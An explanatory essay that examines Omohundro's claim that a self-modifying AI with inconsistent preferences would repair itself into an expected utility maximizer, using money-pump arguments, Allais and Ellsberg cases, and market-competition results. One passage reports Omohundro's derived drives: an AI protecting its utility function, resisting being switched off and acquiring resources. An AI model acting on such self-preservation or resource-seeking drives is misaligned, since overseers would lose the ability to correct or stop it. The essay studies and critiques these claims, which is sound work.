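# Would an exploitable agent repair its own preferences?

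## What is the argument that an exploitable agent will repair itself?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence. It describes an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program) that assigns a value to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Few real agents always choose this way. An agent that doesn't may have inconsistent preferences, and in some situations a clever trader can then offer it a series of deals, each of which it welcomes, that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

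In 2007 and 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would see that this weakness in its preferences exposed it to pointless losses, and would change itself until it chose as the theory prescribes. Whether he was right depends on several separate claims. Some are mathematical, some concern the resources that repair would take, and at least one concerns what an agent with muddled preferences would want to become.

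### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. It is indifferent between them if it is equally willing to take either. In this theory, a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a raffle ticket and a surgical operation are both lotteries. An outcome that is sure to happen is also a lottery, with a single entry of probability 1.

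A utility is a number that stands for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility (EU) of a lottery L, multiply the utility u of each outcome x by its probability p and add up the results:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the theory's best-known advocates in that field, gives an example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose an apple has utility 1 for some agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple from the agent and flip a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The apple's utility is 1, so the agent should trade. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every outcome's utility, or adding a million to each, would not change the agent's choices.

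An EU maximizer is an agent whose choices all fit a single scale of this kind. It can choose as if it were maximizing expected utility without calculating or representing any numbers, just as a tennis player can return a serve without solving equations of motion.

### The four axioms and what follows from them

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences, called axioms, under which an agent's choices will fit such a scale. Textbooks now usually list four of these axioms.

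- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Take someone who has offers of a nursing job in Leeds and a teaching job in Lisbon, and who prefers neither. If she were truly indifferent, an extra £100 a year in Leeds would tip the balance. If it does not, she has no preference between the jobs and is not indifferent either, and her preferences are incomplete.
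- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing. A person who would rather have a weekend in Paris than one in Rome should rather have a one-in-ten chance of Paris than a one-in-ten chance of Rome, if the other nine tickets in each draw win nothing.
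- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it. Someone who prefers £20 to £10, and £10 to losing her house, breaks this axiom if she would refuse to swap the £10 for a gamble between the £20 and the loss of the house at any odds, even a billion to one in her favour.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the result from gambles with known probabilities, such as roulette wheels, to gambles such as horse races, where each agent has to supply its own probabilities.

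Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a fixed set of preferences, and involves no trades, money, rivals or passage of time. It doesn't apply to an agent that breaks an axiom, so it implies nothing about whether that agent will lose anything or want to change. Even Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who are critics of Omohundro, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern in *AI prediction case study 5* with showing that every agent that is not an expected utility maximizer is exploitable. That claim goes beyond the theorem and needs a separate argument.

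### The money pump

The usual argument uses a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it paying for what it could have had for free. In the basic case, the agent has cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, and a trader offers it one swap after another, charging 1 unit of money for each.

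| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Why it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | It prefers C to A | 1 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | It prefers B to C | 2 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | It prefers A to B | 3 |

The agent now holds A, as it did at the start, and is 3 units poorer. Nobody lied to it or forced it. It made each trade because it liked what it would get better, even after the price. It preferred C less 1 unit to A, B less 2 units to C less 1, and A less 3 units to B less 2. Yet it also prefers A to A less 3 units, and it could have kept A without losing any money by not trading. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out.

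The money pump works only if the agent cares about money, would pay 1 unit to satisfy each of its preferences, and considers each offer without thinking about later ones. An agent with foresight predicts its later choices and reasons backward from them before making the first one. It may see that the trades would lose it money and decline them, so a pump against it needs a different design.

In Yudkowsky's version, the agent pays only once. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, ending up with a mushroom slice again and one penny less. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking what is so bad about somebody else having the penny, and replies that the penny can stand for the diner's wasted time, which nobody else gets.

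Inconsistent exchange rates can do the same damage as a cycle. Another of Yudkowsky's characters, Alice, has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than if she had refused every trade, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. As long as apples are worth something to her, she is worse off, however she values oranges relative to apples.

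Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent gives each of two horses a 60 per cent chance of winning a race that only one of them can win. Given those probabilities, £6 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if the first horse wins, and also for the same ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects £12 and pays out at most £10. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair according to the agent's probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

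The agent can't learn from any of these examples which preference to give up. Three options have six strict orderings, and any of the six would stop the pump. In the cycle above, the agent can reach three of them by reversing one preference and the other three by reversing two, but its losses are equally strong evidence for all six.

### Omohundro's argument

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it is hard to argue that an AI which came about in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to argue that disobeying them wastes resources, so he recast the axioms in terms of what he called vulnerabilities. Anything an agent does uses up space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work), and a vulnerability is anything that uses up those resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

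His standard illustration is an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. No trader is involved, but the agent uses up petrol and time driving round the bay in circles. In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he changed the cities to Memphis, New York and Chicago. He also defined the harm more exactly, saying that an exploited system gives up resources and gets nothing in return that makes up for them, "according to its own values". By this definition, the agent can suffer a loss without sharing anyone else's idea of a good life.

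In the Memphis talk Omohundro said that other agents have an incentive to look for a system's irrationalities and take money from it, and that competing species do much the same in nature. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality, but only where a competitor is already taking advantage. In the San Francisco talk he described a male bird that saw its reflection in a car's shiny bumper, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. He said that if birds had evolved around such bumpers, those that ignored them would have left more offspring. The story is an odd example of a flaw in preferences, since the bird's trouble seems to have been a false belief about a reflection, and an EU maximizer with the same belief might have attacked the bumper too. But it does show that a creature can go on losing for a long time without finding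 out why.

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system, one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself, would examine its own structure and consider "not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities". It would then have an incentive to remove every irrationality it found, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The limit of this process is what Omohundro called a rational economic agent, meaning an expected utility maximizer.

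The two papers behind the talks differ slightly in how strongly they state the conclusion. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro wrote that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work. He was a little more careful in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he wrote that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions (rules that give each outcome its utility) and will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour. He called such tendencies drives, and said they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them. So if an AI kept its cyclic preferences because its designers had told it to, that would not refute him.

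Omohundro also had a particular repair in mind. At a Foresight Institute meeting in November 2007, he said that a system gives up little by storing what it wants as a utility function rather than in some other computational form, and that doing so rules out cyclic preferences. It certainly does rule them out, because a utility function gives each option a number, and if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then C's cannot be larger than A's. The claim that the system gives up little is more doubtful. No utility function matches a cycle, so an agent with cyclic preferences cannot just copy them into a new format. It has to drop at least one of them, and how much it gives up depends on how much it cares about the one it drops. Omohundro himself warned in Memphis that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could look very bad from the system's present perspective.

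At the same meeting, he defended completeness by saying that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes, and then it has to choose. That is true, but a system can choose without having a preference. The woman with the two job offers has to choose between Leeds and Lisbon, and she may do so by tossing a coin.

Omohundro relies heavily on this prediction in his wider case. After giving the argument in Memphis, he asked his audience to assume that all AIs want to be rational. He then derived the conclusions that made the paper famous, that an AI built only to play chess would protect its utility function, resist being switched off, and try to acquire more resources. In a later article on the Self-Aware Systems site, he repeated that a chess robot which was not yet fully rational "will be motivated to alter itself to become more rational". The argument is still in use. *The Veto Variable*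 (2026), a paper on human power to override AI systems, lists the drive "to be rational" among Omohundro's drives and treats all of them as independent of the system's goal.

### Supporters and critics

Yudkowsky, the other main advocate, is mostly concerned in the Arbital essay with what an observer may conclude. He argues that if an agent is not visibly defeating itself, we can view it as having consistent utilities. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that if a powerful machine still goes in circles somewhere because avoiding it was too hard, humans will not be able to spot the circle either. That may be a good reason to model a very capable AI as an expected utility maximizer. It does not show that the AI would become one by rewriting its own preferences, since training or competition might have removed the flaws first.

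In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examine Omohundro's paper and deny that being exploitable in theory is enough to drive an AI to become an EU maximizer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, denying that any theorem shows that agents who are not EU maximizers must end up with needlessly bad results. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that behaving as an EU maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses this point to argue against treating expected utility theory as the standard for rational AI.

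### The inference in eight steps

These critics dispute different claims in the argument, so it helps to list the claims separately. A flaw in an agent's preferences will lead it to become an EU maximizer only if all of the following are true.

1. The agent's preferences violate at least one of the four axioms.
2. The violation makes the agent exploitable, meaning that some possible series of offers would produce a sure loss.
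3. The agent is likely to meet such a series, and so to suffer the loss.
4. The agent detects that its own preferences are the cause.
5. No cheaper defence is good enough.
6. The agent, judging by the preferences it has now, prefers the repaired version of itself.
7. The agent can compute the repaired preferences and install them.
8. The agent that results is an EU maximizer.

Omohundro argued mainly that violations make losses possible. His remark about "all possible vulnerabilities" covers dangers that the self-improving system has never met, but the likelihood of a loss still matters because he also sets a condition on the resources that repair takes. If repair takes any resources, a system that weighs their use has to consider the probability and size of the loss, and a flaw that only a very unlikely series of offers could expose may not be worth repairing.

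He had much less to say about less drastic defences. An agent that is losing money to a pump can respond in at least three ways. It can tolerate the losses and leave its preferences and choice procedure unchanged. It can keep its preferences but add a blocking rule to its choice procedure to stop sure losses; the crudest would be never to pay for something it has already given up. Or it can repair its preferences so that they satisfy the axioms. If the losses are large enough, a money pump gives the agent a reason to do something about them, but it takes a further argument to show that the agent must repair its preferences.

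It is also hard to say what the agent would prefer, but for a different reason. An agent with cyclic preferences has to use those same preferences to assess a successor that lacks one of them. Omohundro's drivers, who circle the bay, would all like to save petrol, but it is less clear that a driver who really prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley would agree to give up that preference.

Even a successful repair might not make the agent an EU maximizer. An agent that breaks its one cycle has put A, B and C in order, so this pump no longer works on it. It could still fall short by having gaps in its preferences, like those of the woman choosing between Leeds and Lisbon, or by treating risk in a way that violates independence.

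## Which violations of the axioms make a sure loss possible?

The basic money pump works because the agent considers each swap as if no other would follow. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself should be able to look further ahead. Whether a trader could still guarantee it a loss depends on which axiom its preferences violate. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the fullest attempt to settle this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he looks for a pump against violations of each of the four axioms.

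### Transitivity

An agent can end up with cyclic preferences by following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose it scores options on three criteria and, between any two options, prefers the one that does better on at least two criteria. From best to worst, the options rank A, B, C on the first criterion, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

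As before, a trader offers this agent C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at 1 unit a swap. This time the agent knows the whole list of offers, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It reasons backward. If it held B, it would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B leads to A less 3 units. Refusing B leaves it with C less 1. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse B. Accepting C at the start therefore leads to C less 1, which it prefers to A. It accepts C, refuses B, and the trader leaves. The agent has paid 1 unit for something it likes better than what it had, so it has made an ordinary purchase rather than a sure loss.

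Wlodek Rabinowicz goes through this reasoning in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), then shows that the trader can get round it with a small change, which goes back to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). There are three rounds, and whenever the agent turns an offer down, the trader makes the same offer again in the next round instead of leaving. The number of swaps the agent accepts then alone determines what it ends up with.

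| Swaps accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C less 1 unit |
| 2 | B less 2 units |
| 3 | A less 3 units |

The agent prefers each row to the row above it, although it also prefers the top row to the bottom one. In the last round it will accept whatever swap the trader offers, because the swap moves it one row down the table. In the middle round it knows it will accept in the last, so accepting now means one more swap in total than refusing, and it accepts again. In the opening round it knows it will accept in both later rounds, so refusing would leave it with B less 2 units, and accepting would leave it with A less 3. It prefers A to B even with the extra charge, so it accepts, and pays 3 units to end up with what it already had. Rabinowicz extends the result to cycles of any length, repeated any number of times, provided that the charges never grow large enough to reverse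 a preference.

Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tells the same story about an ice-cream seller who keeps offering to replace a customer's pint of vanilla. Refusing once does not guarantee that she will keep the vanilla, because she may accept the next time he asks.

This reasoning has a weak point. In the opening round, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing, although by its own calculation refusing would be a mistake. An agent that has made one mistake has some reason to expect another, and if it expects certain mistakes, it no longer follows that it will accept in the opening round. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this difficulty by having the trader ask for the money first.

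An example of Gustafsson's shows how this works. In 1955 an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has less prestige, and she prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, which has less still. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. In Gustafsson's telling, a corrupt dean leads her round the cycle at $20 a step. If she had foresight, he could instead make these offers:

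1. She can pay $20, keep the full professorship and go home.
2. If she refuses to pay, she can have the associate post at no charge and go home.
3. If she refuses that too, she can have the assistant post at no charge, or keep the full professorship and pay nothing.

If the dean got as far as offering the assistant post, she would take it over the full professorship. Knowing this, she would accept the associate post when the dean offered it, since she prefers it to the assistant post. Her choice at the start is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. She pays the $20, though she could have had the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

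She can reach this conclusion without trusting her judgement after a mistake. Suppose she could get to the offer of the assistant post without making a mistake. She would then choose sensibly and take it, and since she could foresee this, turning down the associate post would have been a mistake. So she can't get to that offer without making a mistake. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay the $20 is also a mistake.

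The dean could add more offers before these, each costing slightly more than the one after it. If a few pennies never changed any of her preferences, the same reasoning would lead her to pay more than a million dollars.

Cyclic preferences can also make an agent miss a gain. Rabinowicz describes a trader who pays the agent 1 unit for each swap, but offers it something it likes less each time: B for A, then C for B, then A for C. If the agent accepted all three, it would have A again and be 3 units richer. But an agent with foresight refuses the first swap. It would not give up C for A plus a unit, so accepting C would leave it with C, which it likes less than B. It would therefore refuse C too, so accepting B would leave it with B, which it likes less than A. The agent would not find this loss by checking its accounts for pointless payments, because it never made any.

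Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a cycle. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two in her coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. The pumps above don't work on her, because she can refuse to swap one cup for another that she likes equally. Gustafsson turns her preferences into a cycle by attaching small charges to some of the cups, on the assumption that any charge, however small, breaks a tie.

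### Independence

The best-known violation of independence is the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves four lotteries.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| L4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No scale of utilities fits both preferences. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three outcomes. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then

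u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

But if L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other.

To build a money pump, the trader spreads the lotteries over time. A draw succeeds with probability 0.11, and if it fails, neither ticket pays anything. If it succeeds, the "safe" ticket pays $1 million, which makes it equivalent to L3. The "risky" ticket then gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which makes it equivalent to L4, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10.

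The agent starts with the safe ticket. It prefers L4 to L3, so it pays $100 to exchange the safe ticket for the risky one. If the draw then succeeds, the agent has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and the trader offers to exchange that chance for a certain $1 million if the agent pays another $100. An agent that dislikes risking a certain million will probably accept.

| Draw | If it keeps the safe ticket | If it makes both swaps |
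|---|---|---|
| Fails (89%) | Nothing | Loses $100 |
| Succeeds (11%) | $1 million | $1 million less $200 |

The agent is worse off whatever happens. An agent with foresight would avoid this because it would see that it was going to switch back, and so would be paying $100, plus a further charge, to end up with the ticket it already held.

To exploit an agent with foresight, the trader starts it with the risky ticket and asks for $100 not to make a later offer. If the agent refuses to pay and the draw succeeds, the trader will offer to swap the gamble for the certain million at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay now would turn its L4 into L3. It prefers L4 less $100 to L3, so it pays to prevent the later swap. If it had refused both offers, it would have had the same ticket and been $100 better off in every outcome.

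Strictly, this pump also requires the agent to prefer a certain million to a 10/11 chance of five million, which doesn't follow from the paradox's two preferences, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. Gustafsson has another pump that doesn't need this extra preference. A fair coin will give the agent L3 on heads and L2 on tails. The trader offers to leave the agent alone for $100. If the agent refuses, he waits for the coin to land and then offers to replace L3 with L4, or L2 with L1, for $200. The agent would accept in either case, even though the replacements leave its overall chances exactly as they were before the coin toss.

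| Prize | Heads L3, tails L2 | Heads L4, tails L1 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% |

If the agent refuses to pay $100 before the coin lands, it will therefore get the same chances for $200. So it pays the $100, although it could have had those chances for free by refusing every offer. This requires only that the agent prefer a smaller charge to a larger one when the chances are the same, and even a very cautious agent does.

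This pump also works on people who dislike unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone could give such a person a bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. She would then have an even chance of winning, whatever colour is drawn. Once the coin had landed, she would pay to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or black for red, and would still have an even chance of winning.

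### Continuity

The person described earlier would not swap £10 for a gamble between £20 and the loss of her house, whatever the odds. If she held a ticket that pays £20 unless a one-in-a-billion accident costs her the house, she would pay £5 to exchange it for a certain £20. The exchange would leave her with £15, which she prefers to £10, and she prefers £10 to the ticket. She would pay the same £5 if the risk were one in a trillion. The reverse case is an agent who pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a prize.

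Gustafsson says this is only almost a money-pump argument. The loss isn't certain, because the £5 saves the house one time in a billion. It also isn't obviously a loss, since she values every reduction in that risk at more than £5. So she has no vulnerability here by Omohundro's definition. Gustafsson still finds such behaviour fanatical. If her preference for £20 over losing her house is infinitely strong, she should be willing to pay any finite sum to reduce the risk slightly. But he concedes that such a preference might justify this.

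An agent can violate continuity and still be safe from a sure loss. Gustafsson mentions a rule that ranks lotteries by how unlikely they make the worst outcome, breaking ties by how unlikely they make the next worst, and so on. An agent following this rule violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no pump can lead it to a sure loss.

### Completeness

The woman choosing between Leeds and Lisbon has a gap in her preferences. Suppose the Leeds job comes with a £100 bonus. She has no preference for or against swapping it for Lisbon, or for or against then swapping Lisbon for Leeds without the bonus. She might make both swaps and end up £100 worse off, but a trader can't count on her to do so. Gustafsson therefore builds a longer pump, in which a cautious agent with a gap pays at the outset to avoid the risk of ending up with something worse. The dispute is over his assumption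 that the agent ignores its earlier plans at each choice. If she sticks to a plan whenever she has no preference against doing so, she can keep the bonus without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that his pump would fail if rationality required her to do this, but he sees nothing irrational in her abandoning the plan. The dispute matters because his arguments for the full versions of transitivity and independence, and for continuity, all assume completeness.

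### What the pumps have in common

In all these money pumps, the agent knows the whole plan of offers from the start. Without that condition, the argument would prove very little, because a trader who knows more than the agent can take money from it even if it maximizes expected utility.

The agent must also be willing to pay some small amount for whatever it prefers. An agent that cared only about whole coins might find even one coin too much to pay. Gustafsson suggests that the trader could instead ask it to accept a small chance of losing a coin. The trader would then profit only some of the time, but would still risk nothing.

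Whether an agent's preferences form a cycle also depends on how it describes the outcomes. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The man may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences among the four outcomes need not form a cycle. If an agent could redescribe outcomes however it liked, it could explain away any inconsistency, so Gustafsson allows it to distinguish two outcomes only if it could rationally care about the difference.

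Critics most often attack the assumption that the agent acts at each step on its preferences among the options still open. When the dean offers her the assistant post, the academic takes it because she prefers it to the full professorship, whatever she decided earlier. An agent that stuck to its plans, or remembered what it had turned down, might avoid the loss. Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed while the offers last. An agent that changed them halfway through might avoid the loss too, but he counts this in favour of his argument, because the agent has then given up the preferences he was criticising.

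Rabinowicz thinks all exploitation of this kind comes from what he calls disunified decision-making, in which the agent decides on each offer separately when it could decide on all of them together. The gambler who bought a ticket on each of two horses would have refused the pair as a single bet. Similarly, an agent choosing once among all the possible results of the persistent trader's offers would not pick A less 3 units when A was available. Rabinowicz therefore treats the axioms he discusses as advice that applies if an agent makes its decisions one at a time. He adds that it is much easier to decide jointly on bets offered at the same time than on offers spread over time, because an agent may not be able to bind itself to its later choices.

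The philosopher Isaac Levi drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. According to Rabinowicz, Levi objects that an agent facing the persistent trader can never choose to refuse all three offers. At the start it can only answer the first offer and predict its later answers, so it never passes over a better option that it actually has. Its preferences cost it money, but Levi regards this as a tax, not as evidence of irrationality. Rabinowicz replies with a case in which the agent could settle all its answers in advance but still decides one at a time. This agent does have the better option, and it still loses. Which of them is right hardly matters for Omohundro's purposes, because an agent that wants to save resources has a reason to avoid even a tax.

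Gustafsson's purpose differs from Omohundro's in another way. He wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, and he holds that an agent's rationality cannot depend on what situation it happens to meet. He says that he does not assume the situations in his pumps are likely to arise, or aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. An AI deciding whether to spend resources on repairing itself would need to know how likely the situations and the bad effects are.

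### What a self-examining agent would find

Suppose an agent searched its own preferences for a series of offers that would guarantee it a loss, assuming that it would decide on each offer separately. If its preferences were cyclic or like those in the Allais paradox, such a series would exist, and foresight would not make the agent safe. Both results hold even if completeness fails, because the money pumps against these preferences do not assume it. If the agent had a gap in its preferences, the result would depend on how it treated its earlier plans.

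An agent that violated only continuity might find no sure loss. The agent that always minimises the chance of the worst outcome, for example, could search every possible series of offers without finding one, and it would still not be an EU maximizer. So searching for sure losses could lead an agent to remove its cycles and its Allais preferences, but it could not, without some further reason, make every agent an EU maximizer.

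## When does an exploitable agent actually lose anything?

An agent that finds a money pump against itself still has to estimate how likely it is to meet the offers. Suppose accepting them all would lose it £1,000. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting them in any given year, its expected loss is a tenth of a penny a year. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is £100 a year, even though its preferences are no more inconsistent.

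Bales argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation is worth nothing. An agent gains from removing a flaw in its preferences only if someone or something would otherwise have exploited that flaw.

### What an exploiter needs

A trader who wants to run a money pump has to know which preferences are faulty. The corrupt dean knew exactly how the academic ranked his three posts, but a stranger would have to work this out from her choices. Consistency in one area of life also seems to be a poor guide to consistency in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares people's choices between risky prospects in an experiment with their supermarket food purchases, and finds no correlation between how consistent they were in the two.

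The trader also needs the goods. Bales gives the example of an AI whose faulty preferences concern a rare mineral. Only someone who can obtain the mineral could exploit those preferences.

How much the trader can take depends on how often he can run the pump. In *Money pumping* (2009), Armstrong calls a pump strong if it returns the agent to exactly its starting situation, so the trader can repeat it immediately. Cyclic preferences allow a strong pump. Violations of independence allow only a weak pump, because each run involves a lottery draw and the trader then has to wait for another suitable lottery. The ticket holder in the Allais example loses at most $200 per draw, while an agent with cyclic preferences can lose everything it has. In the comments on the post, Armstrong wrote that people do abandon the axioms "and are only moderately exploited".

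Finally, the pump has to pay. If the agent accepts n swaps before it stops, the trader's profit is

profit = n(f − k) − s

where f is the fee for each swap, k is what each swap costs the trader to arrange, and s is what he spent on discovering the preferences. Suppose the discovery takes £50 worth of work, each swap costs 10p to arrange, and the agent will pay 15p. The trader makes 5p a swap and needs more than 1,000 swaps to come out ahead. If the agent will pay only 8p, no number of swaps is enough. If even one coin is too much for the agent, the trader could follow Gustafsson's suggestion and ask for a small chance of a coin. But as *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out, he would then need a physical device that can produce so small a chance.

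These conditions may explain why real money pumps are hard to find. The person who started the LessWrong forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had looked for one on and off for months without success. Other members suggested casinos, but a gambler may be paying for the excitement or may have false beliefs about the odds. The nearest case was a man who would buy a games console, realise he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console at a large loss, then do something similar a few months later. His friends got the consoles cheaply, but none of them said they had encouraged him, and he may simply have been bad at budgeting.

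An AI could be an easier target than he was. Bales notes that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier. A trader with a copy of the AI could test thousands of offers on it in private, which would make s much smaller. If many copies were in use, he could also spread that cost over all of them.

Bales also points out that an EU maximizer can still be exploited. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and states threaten each other with force. None of these methods requires the victim to have inconsistent preferences, so exploiters could still use them against an AI that had repaired its own. This makes the repair less valuable, but how much less depends on the exploiter. The repair would stop a trader whose only method was the money pump,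 but it would do little to stop a fraudster.

### When traders compete

A trader may know an agent's weakness and still be unable to profit from it, because he has rivals. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life. She would pay $10 million for one, but she pays the ordinary price because competing sellers offer apples to everyone at that price. If she believed that only apples from one farm would save her, the farmer could charge her far more.

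In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if a monopolist could exploit her preferences.

Laibson illustrates this with a consumer who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, she gives full weight to what she eats that day and half weight to what she eats on each later day. So today she cares equally about food tomorrow and food the day after. Tomorrow she will care twice as much about that day's food as about the next day's, but she doesn't foresee this. A trader with no rivals makes her one offer today and another tomorrow, each just good enough for her to accept.

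| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Monopolist, after first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| Monopolist, after second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competitive market, after first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competitive market, after second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The monopolist leaves her with less food on each of the three days. Competition prevents this. If he offered her 5.83 units for her 6, a rival could offer 5.9 and still make a profit, and the bidding would continue until no profit was left. At the market price in this example, a unit on one day buys a unit on any other, so no trade can reduce her total. She still changes her mind on day 2, but she gets back what she gave up.

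The theorem requires preferences to be time-separable, which means roughly that what the consumer eats on one day does not affect how much she values food on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative to this condition. The theorem allows her to have any beliefs about her own later behaviour. It also assumes a competitive equilibrium, in which every agent does what it thinks best at the going prices. An agent with cyclic preferences, such as Omohundro's, may have no best choice, because whatever it picks, it likes something else more, so the theorem does not obviously cover it. Laibson's consumer instead has preferences that change from one day to the next.

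Competition would probably still help an agent with a cycle, because rivals would undercut a trader who charged it 1 unit a swap. But they would not go below the cost of making the swap, and the agent would go on swapping. Yariv and Laibson (2004), an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trading itself costs something, consumers could suffer Dutch books, but only if they had false beliefs about their own future behaviour. The consumer in the table, for example, makes two trades in the competitive market and ends up where she began, so if each trade carried a fee, she would have paid two fees for nothing.

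An agent might try to protect itself by never again dealing with anyone who had taken its money. In an early online discussion of money pumps, one commenter replied that a group of clever traders could get round this by each taking a little over a period of years. In Laibson and Yariv's result, more traders make the consumer safer because they compete for the same trade at the same time. Laibson's monopoly example still works with a different trader each day, as long as each is the only one making an offer when he arrives. Traders could therefore still lead an agent round its whole cycle even if it dropped each of them after one swap. But each new trader would have to find out what to offer, or buy that information from the last one, and would have only one fee to pay for it.

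Competition also doesn't prevent every kind of loss. Laibson changes the example so that the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3, and correctly predicts her later choices. In the competitive market she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She eats more on day 1 because she knows that on day 2 she will take food from day 3. Her total is still 6, so this is not a Dutch book, but by her standards on each of the three days, she would have been better off without trade.

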